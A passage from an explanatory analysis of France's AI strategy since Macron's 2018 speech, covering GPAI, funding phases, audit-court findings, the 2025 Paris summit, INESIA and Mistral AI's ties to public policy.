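The result was the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which formally began in June 2020. Its experts worked on trustworthy AI, the future of work, data governance, and innovation. This gave France and Canada an international forum for AI, but it differed considerably from Macron's idea. Governments joined voluntarily, and China did not join. The GPAI's experts mostly ran projects on particular topics, whereas the IPCC regularly assesses the whole state of knowledge.

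In 2024 the GPAI's members merged it with the AI work of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries that already provided its secretariat. France had also helped to draft the OECD's 2019 AI principles, the first AI standard agreed between governments. The merger reduced duplication, but it moved the GPAI further from the independent world body Macron had described.

Two later projects look more like the IPCC. One is the *International AI Safety Report*, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which reviews the scientific evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI. It began with the British government's AI safety summit of 2023. Its method is close to the IPCC's, but its subject is narrower than the one Macron proposed.

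The UN General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025. It has 40 members from around the world and is supposed to summarise research without telling governments what to do. It is the closest match to the 2018 proposal in membership and purpose. But many people had suggested an IPCC for AI by 2025, so the resemblance doesn't prove that Macron's speech led to the panel.

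### Foreign laboratories and French sovereignty

Macron wanted France to depend less on American and Asian technology, yet his government welcomed the companies that supplied it. Le Quotidien du Médecin lists what several of them promised in 2018:

| Company | Plan for France |
|---|---|
| Samsung | Its third-largest research centre, with about 100 researchers in time |
| Fujitsu | A partnership with Inria and a larger French team |
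| IBM | 400 AI experts to be hired by 2020 |
| Google | A Paris team of about 15 leading researchers |
| Microsoft | $30 million over three years for "trustworthy AI" |

DeepMind, Google's sister company, also opened a laboratory in Paris. Facebook, which already had one, gave $2 million for a competition on AI and sustainable development, on top of its contribution to Jean Zay.

In the interview, Macron complained that Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon paid too little tax in Europe and said that such companies might become too big to govern. He seems to have wanted them to run laboratories in France and do business under European rules. These aims are compatible, but a government trying to attract investors may find it harder to be strict with them.

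The case for the laboratories is that they keep talented people in France. Pailhès had hoped that some of their researchers would later start companies, and a few did. The three founders of Mistral AI, France's best-known AI company, came from DeepMind and Meta, Facebook's parent company. Business France, the state agency that promotes investment, presents the foreign laboratories as one of the country's strengths on its page *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The Cour des comptes says France hosts more research and decision-making centres of the world's leading AI companies than any other European country.

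The case against them is that the parent companies choose the research and own most of the results. They also compete with public laboratories for staff, as Villani's colleagues had feared. The Cour des comptes considered France almost completely dependent on foreign technology in generative AI when ChatGPT appeared, nearly five years after the speech. At the start of 2023, only one French company was working on generative models. About ten more emerged within months, which suggests that France had the people to build such models but had lacked the companies and money.

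The laboratories therefore did more for France's workforce than for its technological sovereignty. Microsoft's 2018 investment could fund research in France, but Microsoft would still have to obey American law, so the investment could not reduce the risk the Conseil d'État identified two years later.

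## How did the speech shape later French AI policy?

Macron's 2018 plan ran until 2022, and the government renewed it twice. The second phase covered 2023 to 2025, and Macron launched a third at a summit in Paris in February 2025. Throughout, France had a national coordinator for AI, and Inria coordinated the research. Macron also kept announcing AI policy himself, usually at a summit or a trade fair.

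The speech's influence on Europe is harder to establish. The European Commission presented its own AI strategy on 25 April 2018, less than four weeks later. Macron had called for European action, but the Commission must already have been working on its plan when he spoke.

### The coordinator, Inria and the announcements

The first coordinator worked in a digital agency under the prime minister. In March 2020 the government moved the post to the economy ministry's directorate for business to give industry more attention. The coordinator's staff stayed very small. Inria's role grew in April 2024, when the government renewed its research mandate and added higher education in AI.

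The Cour des comptes thinks this arrangement is now too weak, because AI affects most areas of policy and a coordinator inside one ministry cannot direct the others. It therefore recommended a general secretariat for AI under the prime minister, with its own budget and authority over the other bodies. The coordinator's post was also vacant from July 2025 until March 2026, according to *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, a written question from Valentin to the AI minister in July 2026.

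France also repeated the 2018 sequence of an expert report followed by a presidential plan. A commission led by Anne Bouverot, who chairs the board of the École normale supérieure, and the economist Philippe Aghion reported to Macron in March 2024. The third phase followed eleven months later. Macron had already presented new research centres and an expansion of the Jean Zay supercomputer at the trade fair VivaTech in June 2023.

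Annual events such as VivaTech gave AI political attention but also slowed spending. The Cour des comptes found that officials waited for political confirmation at these events before committing money. This waiting and the complicated procedures of France 2030, the €54 billion investment plan that funded the second phase, delayed the largest programme by three years.

### The second phase

In November 2021, before anyone had evaluated the first phase, the government announced a second phase worth €2.1 billion, of which the state would pay €1.5 billion. The government wanted to train more people in AI, develop "embedded" AI that runs inside devices such as cars, and turn France's scientific strength into business.

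In 2023 the government changed both the budget and the priorities. It moved money within France 2030 and cut the state's share to €1,055 million. After ChatGPT appeared, it also added generative AI to the strategy as a fourth aim. Officials had not foreseen the technology's importance, and even the scientists they consulted in late 2021 for a new €73 million research programme had not treated it as a priority.

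The Cour des comptes gives these figures for 30 June 2025, in millions of euros:

| Area | Programmed | Committed | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and higher education | 688 | 525 | 136 |
| Embedded, low-energy and trustworthy AI | 221 | 185 | 95 |
| Generative AI and computing | 136 | 109 | 50 |
| Adoption by businesses | 10 | 10 | 7.5 |
| **Total** | **1,055** | **830** | **289** |

Six months before the phase was due to end, the state had paid out little more than a quarter of the budget. The biggest item was the IA Clusters, the nine university centres that succeeded and extended the 3IA institutes. The government cut their funding from €450 million to €360 million and their duration from seven years to five, and did not commit the first money until November 2024. Companies were keener than expected, and most of the centres raised far more private money than the required 20%. But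 the grants mainly pay for temporary staff, so universities still have to find permanent posts for the people who will teach AI.

The switch to generative AI went better. The state put €58 million into shared open resources for it and €40 million into the Jean Zay supercomputer, more than tripling its capacity to 126 petaflop/s. Researchers still asked for over five times the computing time available. In early 2023, the coordinator was already meeting the future founders of French generative AI companies, most of which did not yet exist. The Cour des comptes considers the switch a success, although most of the money arrived late. By mid-2025, the state had paid only 15% of what it had committed to generative AI, excluding Jean Zay.

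#### One per cent for business adoption

Two-thirds of the money for the second phase went to research and higher education and 1% went to helping businesses adopt AI, although officials came to describe the phase as an effort to spread AI through the economy.

France 2030 generally supports companies that supply a technology rather than those that buy it. Officials expected a successful AI start-up to reach more customers than advisers visiting firms one at a time. When they cut the budget in 2023, they reduced IA Booster, the only scheme for adopters, from €25 million to €10 million.

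IA Booster offered smaller firms training, then a paid study of where AI might help them, then a plan for carrying it out. More than 20,000 people followed the online sessions, but only about 700 firms took the study and 120 went on to the plan. The government had considered a fourth step, help testing the chosen system, but dropped it for lack of money. Firms took eight to ten months to go from first showing interest to having a project they could start. The national coordinator's office concluded that the scheme could not grow large enough. That supports the officials' doubts about individual advice, but they did not replace it with anything larger until the third phase.

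### The Paris summit and the third phase

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with representatives from more than 100 countries. About sixty countries signed the summit's declaration, but the United States and Britain did not.

Macron closed the first day with a speech to investors, published as *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025). His main announcement was €109 billion of private investment in France over the coming years, mostly for data centres and computing. He said this matched recent American announcements, relative to France's size.

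The figure is about seventy times the €1.5 billion of 2018, but that earlier sum was public money the government had promised to spend. The later one is the total that companies and funds plan to spend, and they can change those plans. In *Politique numérique d'Emmanuel Macron*, a critical study for the liberal-conservative think tank Institut Thomas More, Dalmont (2025) calculates that over 70% of the later sum comes from outside Europe. The investors include Brookfield of Canada, the Emirati backers of an AI campus, Microsoft and Amazon. Macron said that some of the money was foreign, but did not say how much.

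The state contributed little to the third phase at first. The measures announced in 2025 included €100 million for "AI Pioneers", which funds risky joint projects between public laboratories and companies, and €25 million for chips and related software. Another €40 million for university chairs was unspent money from the second phase, and €170 million for cloud services and computing was already in a separate plan. The Cour des comptes judged the announced sums to be far below those of the earlier phases. In June 2026 the government added €655 million through France 2030, according to Valentin, which would close much of the gap if the money is new.

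#### "Osez l'IA"

In July 2025 the government launched a plan called "Osez l'IA" ("dare to use AI") for the businesses it had neglected. The plan was based on an estimate that only 13% of small and medium-sized firms used AI. By 2030 the government wants all large groups, 80% of small and medium-sized firms and half of very small ones to use AI, and 15 million working people to have received training.

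To meet these targets, the state is recruiting 300 "AI ambassadors", opening an online academy, guaranteeing loans and paying 40% of the cost of a study like those of IA Booster. The targets are very ambitious given these measures. Informal use may help, since the court cites a Microsoft study that ranks France among the five countries where people use AI most, but an employee using a chatbot is a much smaller change than a firm reorganising its work around AI.

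#### INESIA

France also set up a national institute for AI evaluation and security, INESIA, in January 2025. It brings together four existing bodies: Inria, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the national testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, the team that analyses digital platforms. The economy ministry's business directorate and the prime minister's office for defence and national security run it jointly. Britain had set up the first such institute in 2023, and France was the only EU country in the institutes' international network when the Cour des comptes reported.

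INESIA is not a separate legal entity. The government planned €36 million for evaluation and security work, but by June 2025 it had committed none of the money and had not chosen a body to manage it. This suggests that safety was not the most urgent part of the programme, though INESIA's member bodies could still work with their own staff.

### The speeches of 2018 and 2025

Macron praised French talent in both his 2018 and 2025 speeches. In 2018 he went on to discuss laboratories, chairs and the fear that researchers would leave. In 2025 he talked mainly about numbers, promising to raise the output of AI specialists from 40,000 a year to 100,000. These figures closely match those of the IA Clusters, which trained 39,200 people in 2023 and have a goal of 101,600 for 2030. Macron called the specialists data scientists, but the clusters' 2023 total includes 9,000 students on bachelor's courses,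 7,000 people in continuing education and only 2,200 doctoral students.

Macron's position on regulation changed more. In 2018 he wanted a European framework before France opened its data, and told *WIRED* that companies would have to open their algorithms in return for public money. In Paris he promised investors simpler rules, in line with those in the rest of the world, and said nothing about opening algorithms. He said France would build data centres the way it had rebuilt Notre-Dame cathedral, with a firm deadline, short procedures and one person in charge.

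In 2025, Macron was most concerned that Europe would be too slow. He defended copyright, human creativity and the protection of children, but only in a few sentences. This was partly because of his audience, as he left the discussion of regulation and the public interest to the heads of government who met the next day.

Macron had become more practical about sovereignty. In 2018 he had hoped that French data would help create French champions. Seven years later France had some, and he asked large European companies to buy from them, as American, Chinese and Indian companies favour their own suppliers. He also offered low-carbon nuclear electricity for data centres ("plug, baby, plug"), which the earlier plan had hardly considered. But he wanted American and Asian partners as well, and many of the data centres will belong to foreign owners, so the 2018 contradiction over foreign research laboratories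 now applies to infrastructure.

### Decisions since the summit

In February 2026 Macron spoke at the next AI summit, in New Delhi. He defended European regulation against American critics, arguing that Europe could be a safe place for AI and still attract investors. He also devoted much of the speech to protecting children online. The speech was closer to his 2018 position than his Paris speech had been.

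That November Macron returned to safety in more detail. Governments and companies signed a text on safe and secure advanced AI, which the Élysée published as *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). The Next Web, in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), reported that the signatories included six countries and ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

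Macron also wanted more computing power under European control. His goal was one gigawatt by the end of 2028, at a cost of about €50 billion over five years (Njeh, 2026, *IA : Macron veut doter l'Europe d'un gigawatt de capacité de calcul*). He asked for part of Europe's capacity to go to European companies and said he would argue for the strategy in the EU budget negotiations, so much of the money is still uncertain.

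On 2 December 2026 France, Germany, Italy, Poland, the Netherlands, Finland and Luxembourg launched the European Future AI Initiative with the European Commission. The Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) describes a research laboratory that will combine public computing capacity with private investment. Macron built his 2018 research programme around French universities and Inria, with Europe as a partner, whereas the new project starts at the European level.

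AI policy also has more critics in France than it did in 2018. *Souveraineté et emplois* (Molierac, 2026) describes AI as a major political subject and reports that senators questioned the AI minister, Anne Le Hénanff, about the government's strategy on 4 November. A month later, the candidates for the 2027 presidential election discussed AI. According to Euronews' *France's AI crossroads* (2026), they agreed that France must prepare for economic and social upheaval but disagreed about how to achieve technological sovereignty and what Europe should do.

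### Verdicts on the strategy

The most thorough assessment is the audit court's report of November 2025. The court ranked France first in Europe in AI, including generative AI, and judged it comparable to any competitor except the United States and China. France had over 1,000 AI start-ups in 2025, twice as many as in 2021, and they raised nearly €2 billion in 2024.

The court also cites international rankings. It reports that France rose from 13th in 2024 to 5th in 2025 in the Global AI Index, compiled by the British media company Tortoise. A rise of eight places in one year probably owes more to the new companies, or to how the index weighs its data, than to policies begun seven years earlier. A Stanford ranking is closer to what the speech promised. In that ranking, France rose from 5th in 2021 to 3rd in 2023 on research, training and infrastructure, where public bodies do most of the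 work.

The same auditors reviewed each of Villani's recommendations and found that about a third remained largely unimplemented. They relied partly on information from the national coordinator, who had an interest in a good result, so the true share may be higher. The main gaps they found were in training outside specialist AI courses, business adoption, access to data and the use of AI in government. The strategy has included no spending on AI in government since 2023. In July 2025 an official review put the cost of bringing AI into university teaching at €300 million to €500 million over five years, but the government had not budgeted for it.

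Dalmont is much harsher. He counts 23 presidential speeches on digital subjects since 2017 and argues that Macron favoured spectacle over strategy. Macron praised deregulation, then regulation, then asked for a regulatory pause, while France continued to depend on foreign chips and cloud services. Dalmont's criticism of the announcements is fair, but the move towards regulation was less clear-cut than he suggests. He dates it to May 2018, although Macron had already asked for European rules at the Collège de France in March. Dalmont also judges energy, telecoms and online public services, which the AI strategy was never meant to fix, and the low rankings he quotes mostly measure these areas.

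The auditors and Dalmont start from very different views of the state, but both say the government has done too little to support French technology companies by buying from them.

Valentin, a deputy from the right-wing UDR party, drew on the audit when he asked the government to review the strategy target by target. He singled out its aim to win 10% to 15% of the world market for embedded AI by 2025. The Cour des comptes gives no market share, but it found that French makers of embedded AI hardware were struggling to raise money and stand out from foreign competitors, which makes reaching the target unlikely.

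Valentin's evidence on cloud services is weaker. He compares the 70% of the European market that three American companies held in 2025 with the 25% that European companies held in 2017. These figures cover different groups of companies, so they can't show how much market share European companies lost. He also asked where the government would host the "sovereign" chatbot it has promised all public employees by the end of 2026. A week after the question appeared, the ministry had not replied.

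### Mistral as a test

Macron's supporters can cite Mistral AI as evidence that the strategy worked. Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded the company in Paris in April 2023, and it soon released language models that competed with American ones.

The speech had little influence on the founders' education. Mensch and Lample studied at the École polytechnique and Lacroix at the École normale supérieure, all before 2018. Mensch wrote his doctorate at Inria, within the research system that the strategy was supposed to strengthen, and finished it in 2018.

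Mistral's founders have a closer link to the speech through their former employers. Mensch worked at DeepMind's Paris laboratory, which the company announced on the day of the conference. But Lample and Lacroix came from Facebook's Paris laboratory, which had opened in 2015 under Hollande. Foreign companies were already coming to France to recruit researchers, and DeepMind might have done the same without a national strategy.

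Public bodies did help Mistral once it existed. Bpifrance, the state investment bank, joined its first funding round of €105 million in June 2023, though an American fund led the round. Mistral also used Leonardo, a supercomputer in Italy that the EU partly funded, in its early work. Since 2025, Bpifrance, Mistral, the chip maker Nvidia and an Emirati fund have been partners in a planned 1.4-gigawatt AI campus near Paris. Macron praised Mistral's contract with Peugeot and Citroën in his summit speech, and Njeh quotes him saying that the new European computing capacity would let it "stay in the competition".

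Valentin objects that Mistral's main investors are not European. That was truer in Mistral's first two years than after September 2025, when ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-production machines, became its largest shareholder.

Little of this help came from the 2018 plan. Bpifrance dates from 2012, and Leonardo belongs to a European programme. The plan's clearest contribution was the coordinator, who was in contact with the founders of France's main generative AI companies, often before they decided to set up in France. Nobody can say how many would have gone elsewhere without that contact.
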